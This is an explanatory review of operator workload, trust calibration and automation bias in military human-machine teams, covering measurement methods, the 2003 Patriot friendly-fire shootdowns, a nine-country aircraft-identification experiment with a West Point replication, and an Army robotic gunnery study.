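# Operator workload and trust in AI decision aids in crewed and uncrewed military formations

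## Workload, trust and automation bias, and how they are measured

Crewed-uncrewed teaming, called manned-unmanned teaming in older texts, means operating crewed and uncrewed vehicles as one formation, such as a helicopter with a scouting drone, an armoured platoon with robotic vehicles, or a fighter with several uncrewed jets. Crews in these formations increasingly work with decision aids, which are software that recommends a classification, target, assignment or plan for a person to accept or reject. Human-factors researchers study how people and machines work together, including how much one person can supervise before things go wrong and what makes that person follow or ignore the software's advice. Most of their answers come from laboratories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines,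 and most of those studies took place in a lab and had limited bearing on real operations.

### One pilot, four drones

A fighter pilot might fly one jet while supervising four collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets built to fly with crewed fighters and carry out orders from their pilots. The drones fly well ahead and search with their radars. Every so often, the pilot's display shows that drone 3 has found an aircraft. The software classifies it as hostile and recommends that drone 2 attack. The pilot can accept or reject the recommendation, or open the radar track to check the evidence first. The pilot must also fly the jet, answer the radio and monitor fuel.

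Workload is how much of the pilot's limited mental capacity these tasks take up. When they demand more than the pilot has, the pilot is overloaded and slows down, drops tasks or does them badly. Performance can also suffer from underload, when the pilot has almost nothing to do, such as on a quiet patrol with the drones flying themselves and no contacts for an hour. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a low workload, so the operator has less capacity than usual when an emergency suddenly arises. They based this theory on a review of earlier work. If it holds, the attention freed by taking tasks away from a pilot is not necessarily available later.

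Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a pilot notices that drone 3 has turned, understands that it did so because an enemy radar locked on to it, and anticipates that it will be out of position in a minute. Low workload does not guarantee situation awareness, because a pilot whose drones handle everything may feel relaxed but not know where the drones are.

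Most of the field uses the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from the beliefs that shape it, the intention it shapes, and the behaviour that follows only if circumstances allow. Reliance (leaving the system in charge of a task without intervening) and compliance (acting on a recommendation, alert or prompt) are both behaviours. A pilot may trust the software and still not use it because there is no time to set it up. It seems just as possible that a pilot with doubts accepts the advice because there is no time to do anything else.

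Lee and See also separated three kinds of information that trust can rest on. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. If the pilot has only watched the classifier get thirty contacts right, that trust rests on performance alone, and trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A pilot who also knows how the classifier reaches its labels, and what kinds of aircraft its designers had in mind, has some way to guess when it might get the next contact wrong.

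Safety depends on trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and how far it deserves trust in that situation. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See added two important refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. If a classifier is excellent on fast jets at high altitude and poor on slow aircraft near the ground, a pilot with one overall opinion of it will misjudge it in both cases.

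Poor calibration leads to misuse or disuse of automation, terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. The software flags 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless contacts, or about 50. About 50 of the pilot's 59 alerts are therefore false, and the pilot learns to ignore the software even though its error rates sound low.

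Automation bias is following an automated aid instead of checking the evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the software labels an airliner hostile and the pilot accepts the attack. An omission error is missing what the aid missed, as when a second fighter never appears on the drones' list and the pilot does not look at the jet's own radar. Researchers use the term differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and attribute the failure to notice missing advice to complacency, while the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) counts both errors as automation bias.

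According to that 2010 review, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. That claim is sweeping and predates today's AI systems, but if it is even roughly right, telling pilots to be careful would do little to prevent the bias.

### Checking costs attention

Workload and trust are linked because checking advice takes effort. To check one recommendation, the pilot has to open the track, compare its speed and height with what a hostile aircraft would do, and perhaps look for a civilian identification signal. This uses the same limited capacity the pilot needs to fly the jet. The 2010 review found complacency under this condition, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A busy pilot has to drop something, and it is easy to skip checking an aid that has usually been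 right.

Trust can also affect workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, cite an experiment in which people reported a higher workload as their trust in an unreliable system fell, presumably because they now had to watch it. They also note that some studies find people hand more over to automation when a task gets hard, while others find they take control back because they feel exposed. Busy operators therefore tend to check automation less, but there are exceptions. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that large differences between individuals make automation use hard to predict.

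In an example with invented numbers, the software gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. It marks 25 as low-confidence, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Checking a recommendation takes 20 seconds and always shows whether it is correct.

| Operator | Checks made | Time spent checking | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 2,000 s (33 min 20 s) | 0 |
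| Checks low-confidence advice only | 25 | 500 s (8 min 20 s) | 2 |

If the 100 recommendations arrive over a 30-minute mission, even a pilot who does nothing else can't check them all. The selective operator spends about 63 seconds for each error caught. Checking the other 75 recommendations would take another 1,500 seconds and catch two more errors, at 750 seconds each. Whether that is worth the time depends on how serious the errors are, which could range from a wrong route to an attack on an airliner.

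The selective strategy also depends on how well the confidence labels identify wrong recommendations. If the software assigned the labels at random, the 25 marked recommendations would contain two or three of the wrong ones on average, and the operator would accept seven or eight errors after the same 500 seconds of work.

An operator who accepts every recommendation may still have well-calibrated trust. If the operator correctly believes that the software is right 90% of the time, they will still accept about ten errors in every hundred recommendations. They lack resolution and specificity, meaning a sense of which tenth of the advice is doubtful. Checking recommendations doesn't help with omission errors, because a target that the software never listed has no recommendation to check. Finding it requires searching the raw picture, which takes more time.

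### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure operators' workload or trust is to ask them. For workload, the standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s at NASA's Ames Research Center. After a task, the operator rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means more load on every scale.

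The original procedure then weights the scales. The operator sees each possible pair, 15 in all, and picks the member of the pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose the pilot rates mental demand 80, physical demand 20, temporal demand 90, performance 40, effort 70 and frustration 30, and the comparisons give weights of 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The weighted score is 1,090 ÷ 15, or about 73, while the plain average of the six ratings is 55. The ratings are weighted because people mean different things by "workload". According to NASA's manual, an earlier nine-scale version weighted the ratings by each person's own definition, which reduced the scatter between raters.

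Some researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings. In the example, this moves the score by 18 points, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which version each used. Weighting can also give odd results, because no scale can count for more than a third of the total, even if time pressure completely dominated the task, and a scale that loses every comparison is dropped.

*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises a more fundamental objection that applies to both versions. Averaging the ratings makes sense only if the step from 40 to 50 means the same as the step from 80 to 90, and the same on frustration as on effort. The paper notes that nobody had investigated whether the ratings have this property, despite the questionnaire's popularity. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for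 research on people and robots, gives the instrument 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. The scores can still be useful for comparing the same pilots on the same task with and without an aid, but these problems are reasons not to treat 60 as a threshold of overload or as twice 30. Timing is another weakness, since a single rating after the mission combines forty calm minutes with the two in which the pilot lost track of what was happening.

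Researchers usually measure trust with the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Operators rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so they reversed the distrust ratings and added all the ratings into a single score.

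In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption for the US Army Research Laboratory. They pooled 604 questionnaires from six experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. They removed 101 of these, including incomplete forms, forms with contradictory answers or the same answer to every item, and forms completed within six seconds. Nearly all of the discarded forms came from one experiment, which had also used stand-ins for missing participants. A factor analysis of the remaining 503, which grouped items that people answered alike, found that trust and distrust were related but distinct factors. Several trust items were near duplicates, with correlations as high as 0.9, and the item about familiarity with the system fitted poorly.

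Wright and colleagues reanalysed one experiment with 20 participants, and the results are weak evidence on whether scoring trust and distrust separately matters in practice. The single combined score fell significantly when participants had to fill in gaps in the aid's reasoning themselves, compared with a version in which the aid filled them in. When the items were scored separately, average trust fell from 5.2 to 4.5, just short of statistical significance, and distrust did not change reliably. A better argument for separating them is that an operator can apparently think an aid unreliable without becoming suspicious of it. The trust items tracked participants' own estimates of the aid's errors in all four conditions, but the distrust items did so in only one.

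Researchers often adapt the wording of such checklists to their own system, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated survey can easily invalidate it. Keeping the original wording is also risky, because surveys written for simpler automation or for human colleagues may miss what is peculiar to teams of people and autonomous machines. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines this concern. In 2023, the US Defense Department started a centre for measuring calibrated trust. As part of that work, Short, Cady and colleagues used a new survey for AI-enabled weapons to collect trust data from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat and simulations (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*).

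### Freeze probes

Pilots who have missed something do not know they have missed it, so their ratings of their own situation awareness can be misleading. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, tests pilots instead. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the pilot cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as where the four drones are, which contact threatens drone 3 and where that contact will be in a minute. These three questions test noticing, understanding and anticipating, respectively. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record and restarts the mission.

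The method's great advantage is that its questions have right answers. However, it requires a simulation that can be paused, which rules out real flight. Pilots may also learn from the questions what to watch after the restart. Because the displays are blank during questioning, the score depends on memory, so a pilot who remembers little but knows exactly where to look on the screen may work perfectly well and still score badly. Researchers can instead ask questions while the mission runs, but answering them takes attention and adds to the workload.

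### Behaviour

*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024), a review completed at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in 2023, searched ten years of literature for questionnaires, physiological signals and behavioural measures of trust. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how suitable each measure was for aircrew at work. The review recommended 28 measures, recommended another 23 with caution, and did not recommend 6. Behavioural measures, which software can log without asking operators anything, did best overall, and the Jian checklist was one of the two top-rated questionnaires. The review highly recommended five behaviours. For each, the right-hand column below adds an explanation other than trust.

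| Behaviour | What the observer records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The operator uses the system's recommendation | The operator checked it and agreed, or had no time to check |
| Delegation | The operator gives the system a task that the operator could do by hand | The task is tedious |
| Intervention | The operator overrides the system, even when it is right | The operator wants practice, or has orders to fly by hand |
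| Reliance | The operator leaves the system alone, even when it makes mistakes | The operator never noticed the mistake |
| Response time | The delay between a prompt and the operator's action | The operator was busy with something else |

The ratings reflect research quality and practicality in the cockpit. They do not establish that behaviour reveals the attitude that Lee and See called trust. On their account it often does not, because workload and circumstances also affect whether people act on their trust. In the experiment by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, Army aviators' stated trust did not predict their use of automation. Such a gap could mean that the questionnaires failed, or that questionnaires and behavioural measures capture different things. The second explanation fits the definitions better.

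*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment similar to the opening scene, except that the mission was search and rescue and participants had no jet to fly. They supervised four or eight simulated drones that recommended flight paths to tornado survivors. The quality of the advice switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. The analysis distinguished between accepting a recommendation without reading it, reviewing it before accepting, and rejecting it. This detail helps because a plain acceptance rate combines the first two responses and so doesn't separate automation bias from careful work.

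### Physiology

Sensors can monitor operators continuously without asking them questions. The heart speeds up under strain, pupils widen with mental effort, an eye tracker records where the operator looks and for how long, and electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. There is a reasonable basis for using these to measure workload, although pupils also respond to light and the heart to physical exertion. Trust is harder to measure this way. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley left physiological measures out of their trust analysis because the suitable ones all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

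The published accuracy figures look better than that judgement suggests. Gibbs and colleagues cite a 2016 study that classified trust correctly in 71% of responses from EEG and skin conductance, and a 2022 study that reached 94% from EEG in a system-monitoring task. But such classifiers need examples labelled "high trust" and "low trust". In the drone experiment, the labels came from the participants, who rated their trust from 1 to 5 about once or twice a minute. Gibbs and colleagues dropped six people whose ratings hardly varied and split everyone else's ratings at that person's own median, so the same rating could count as low trust for one participant and high trust for another. A model trained on these labels can at best reproduce the questionnaire's results, including its faults.

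Researchers also disagree about whether signs of high workload, such as a widened pupil, indicate lower or higher trust. Gibbs and colleagues suggested that a higher mental load may indicate lower trust, since an overwhelmed user feels uncertain. Research on complacency found the opposite pattern, with heavily loaded operators relying more on the automation.

### Measuring calibration

Designers most want to measure calibration, which is how well an operator's trust matches how trustworthy the system is, but none of these instruments measures it directly. Trust and trustworthiness are measured in different units, so nobody can say whether a trust rating of 5.2 out of 7 is right for software that is correct 90% of the time. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed experiments that tried to improve calibration and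 found that weak measurement often limits the conclusions they can support.

Experimenters can get around this problem by comparing how often an operator accepts right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. The three operators in the worked example had similar overall acceptance rates of 100%, 90% and 92%. All three accepted every one of the 90 correct recommendations, but of the 10 wrong ones, the first operator accepted all, the second none and the third two. To see that difference, experimenters have to plant wrong advice and know which advice it was. If the aid had made no mistakes during the trial, the first two operators would both have accepted everything, and the experimenters could have told them apart only by the time they took.

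## Identifying aircraft with an automated aid: the Patriot shootdowns and a nine-country experiment

Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft after its software reported an incoming missile. Three aircrew died in the two accidents. The accidents are useful evidence on how crews treat wrong advice because investigators know which of the machine's outputs were wrong, much as experimenters do when they plant errors.

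Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system in which a radar tracks objects, software classifies them, and operators in a control station oversee the launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A crew that acts on a wrong classification in semi-automatic mode is complying with bad advice, whereas a crew that lets the system fire in automatic mode is relying on it.

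According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the Patriot batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no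 reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction.

The Patriot software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, so the aircrew had no reason to think anything was wrong.

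Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. By his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

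The official summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war, is shorter and somewhat different. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, which it did not specify. If Hawley is right, nobody misjudged the F/A-18, because the operators were looking at a false track and may not have known the jet was there.

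The operating mode in the Tornado case is less clear. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", but the Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They probably mean the Tornado case, since Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode.

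### What the investigators blamed

Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, finding that it had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

The transponder was one of eight contributory factors the RAF board listed. The board thought the classification criteria were far too broad for the known Iraqi threat, and the rules of engagement too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board also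 criticised the airspace planning and the instructions to aircrew. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

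Hawley's inquiry for the Army began in 2004, when the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace, where the software is more likely to misclassify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance said not to use automatic mode. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the system and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

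Hawley thought the Army also misunderstood the operators' new job. Operators who once controlled engagements now monitored a machine that did so, and people are bad at watching for rare failures and stepping in at short notice. Training consisted largely of rote drills. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called the recommendation hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

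Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is an expert but not neutral. However, the RAF board's findings on training were much the same as his. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is harder to corroborate because the public summary leaves out so much.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This made them nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. The Army later added more oversight of engagements and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, by 2017 training was not much longer, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not go as expected.

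### How often a hostile label is right

Whether a crew should trust a hostile label depends on what is in the sky as well as on the software. Take an illustrative classifier that flags 95% of hostile tracks (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of friendly ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 friendly tracks, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 hostile calls are right, or about 16%. If h is the hostile share of all tracks, then

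share of hostile calls that are right = (sensitivity × h) ÷ [sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)].

The same classifier can be excellent or almost worthless:

| Hostile share of tracks | Hostile calls that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 4,600 | 0.4% |

The last row uses the ratio from Iraq, where the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. Crews had trained for a ratio closer to those at the top of the table.

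Patriot did much better than this invented classifier. Nine of its eleven engagements (82%) were against real missiles. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. This rate is rough, because many flights never came near a battery, others passed several, and it leaves out any aircraft that the software mislabelled but nobody shot at. It still shows how demanding the task was, since with the same ratio of missiles to sorties, keeping wrong engagements to one in a hundred would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties.

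A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose another test, also 95% accurate on both kinds of track, examines the 590 tracks flagged in the example with 100 hostile tracks. It confirms about 90 hostile tracks and 25 friendly ones, so 78% of the remaining hostile calls are right, but five more missiles are missed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have an independent check. The software already counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, so querying a faulty transponder again could only repeat the mistake. The crew would have learned more by calling someone with a wider view of the airspace.

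### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify them and fire interceptors. They offer almost the same settings, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt, but the Army and Navy use them quite differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | A 2002 manual makes automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour decisions by the crew |
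| Identification | Crews before 2003 learned to trust the software's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify tracks by hand even in an automatic setting |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Best-known failure | Two friendly aircraft shot down after false missile reports | An airliner shot down although the system had identified it correctly |

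In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Greater human control did not prevent the error, and in this case the crew's judgement was less accurate than the system's output.

The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much its people defer to a machine, but it can't show which choice is safer. This is because its evidence on normal practice comes from manuals and training documents, not from observing crews, and nobody has compared each service's accidents with the number of encounters it handled. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to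 the Peril of AI*.

The contrast in philosophy may also matter less in an emergency. Under the Navy's 1991 manual, crews that get no IFF reply should have as many other air units as possible investigate the contact, or assume it is an enemy if there is too little time. A Navy crew with one minute to decide and no IFF reply might well have fired on the Tornado too.

More human control is useful only when the person has the time and information to improve on the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Hawley also accepts that crews facing a mass ballistic missile attack would need a high degree of automation.

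### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking, so a finding of bias requires a check that the operators could have made but didn't. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did query the IFF. The track met the criteria, and the rules allowed them to fire. They could have radioed the neighbouring battery to ask about the track, or waited to see whether it changed, but they believed a missile was about to hit them. Nobody knows whether they doubted the classification.

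There is still a case for blaming overtrust, because Hawley's team identified misuse of automation as a major contributor to both shootdowns and the Army had explicitly taught crews to trust the system. But a crew that follows such training is obeying its organisation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment* that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior leadership, not with an individual's automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use "automation bias" more broadly, for a bias that organisations can build into doctrine and training. The choice of definition affects the remedy, because warning operators about automation bias will do little if their orders and drills still reward firing early.

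The F/A-18 shootdown fits the narrow definition even less well. The false track was a system error. The tactical director then misunderstood what the launcher order would do in automatic mode, which is different from accepting a recommendation to fire. Automation bias could explain why the director believed the track or failed to abort the missile, but there is little evidence for either.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to how the military buys software. Contractors typically fix a system's requirements early, and operators get to try it only when major changes have become too expensive. The article cites an early Patriot interface that the Army fielded because it had already spent the money, even though Hawley had found it dangerously easy to set wrongly. It also describes a 1991 Patriot failure that can be explained without overtrust. A timing error that grew as the computer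 ran kept a battery from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

The record from 2003 is therefore stronger evidence of system error and poor procedure than of operator bias. A working transponder or narrower criteria would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew's attitude. A more sceptical crew might also have saved it, but the same readiness to trust the system contributed to nine engagements of real missiles. Accident reports cannot show how much scepticism would have been right, because they cover only cases where trust turned out badly.

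### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared the same people's judgement before and after advice. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and plan in advance.

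Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from a supposed team member and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. Participants in a control condition got no advice and could not change their answers.

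The main measure was whether participants changed their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more on hard rounds and less if they had done well in practice. The human adviser had more influence than the AI when both had extensive testing, but less when both were still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with almost no background to be wary of AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about the right amount. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. In the unadjusted averages, switching peaked around the typical level of background, then fell and levelled off.

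The rise and fall is reasonably well supported, but the interpretation is less secure. The curve combines switches towards right and wrong advice, so it shows how often people switched, not how well they judged the advice. The most knowledgeable also switched less often than the novices (16% against 20%). If the novices' rate is a sign of aversion to AI, it is hard to see why the lower rate would be appropriate reliance. Very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

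The task was also very hard for participants, who got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced about 2.5. Some of what looks like overreliance may therefore be sensible, because a person who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Because the labels were assigned at random, a public sample can show whether a label such as "AI" or "extensively tested" changes people's behaviour. It cannot provide an error rate for trained Patriot crews, who read radar tracks, work under rules of engagement and may die if they wrongly dismiss a threat. The participants also committed to an answer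 before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the missile symbol first and had no earlier judgement of their own to defend.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

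Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young public sample switched about equally often for both. The cadets' distinction between advisers is a better sign of calibration than a low switching rate, which someone who ignored all advice would also have.

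The study cannot show that training made the difference, although the result seems to conflict with the 2010 review's claim that training does not prevent automation bias. Cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public sample. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference, but not for the three years between the surveys or for the public sample coming from nine countries. AI background did not predict errors in this analysis, so there is little support for the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them. The cadets were also students with no other work to do during the task, so the result is weak evidence about operators at a busy control station.

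The study also reports "algorithm aversion", defined as rejecting correct AI advice, in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably overstate the problem. The study counts people as following advice only if they switch to it, and judging by the number of trials, it seems to have included those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received correct advice would therefore count as having rejected it, because there was no answer to change.

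Neither experiment tested omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after the adviser had said something.

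## Soldiers and ground robots: gunnery crews and a swarm commander

Patriot operators mainly had to judge a machine's classification of a track. Soldiers who work with ground robots also have to drive and aim them, so it matters how many people each robot needs. In US military experiments, the Army gave each armed robotic vehicle two dedicated operators and a supporting crew, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave one commander a swarm of about a hundred small robots. The fighter pilot with four drones falls between these extremes.

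### Wingman: a crew of five for one robot

In the Army's Wingman project, a crew of five in a command vehicle controlled an armed robotic vehicle. The commander gave the fire orders. One operator drove the robot by remote control or by setting waypoints, and a gunner aimed and fired its weapon. A fourth soldier found targets with a long-range sensor, and the fifth drove the command vehicle. The robot's software could find possible targets and keep the weapon pointed at them, but the gunner decided whether to fire.

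Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, tested this arrangement on a simulated gunnery range. They analysed data from 12 pairs of West Point cadets, who served as the robot's driver and gunner. A retired Army master gunner played the commander, and the simulation filled the other two roles. After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair completed five engagements in which targets stayed up for 100 seconds, then five at the Army's standard of 50 seconds. Each engagement was worth up to 100 points, and 70 was a pass.

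When the time was halved, the average score rose from 61 to 65, and the pairs passed 31 of their 60 engagements, up from 27. Their NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand fell from 44 to 35. Schaefer and colleagues found this promising for the software's design, since Army crews normally train for six months before they qualify. But every pair did the slower exercise first, so practice may have hidden the effect of time pressure. An expert also told the cadets when to fire, so it is hard to know how well they would have done alone after five minutes of training.

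The study's main purpose was to find ways to measure trust within such a team. The cadets filled in questionnaires while wristbands recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, and cameras and microphones recorded their faces and speech. Gunners reported a much higher workload than drivers, but drivers had the higher heart rate throughout. The researchers had expected a trusting operator to be calm, with a slow but variable heartbeat and low skin conductance. Heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance all rose above resting levels, a pattern that matches neither high nor low trust.

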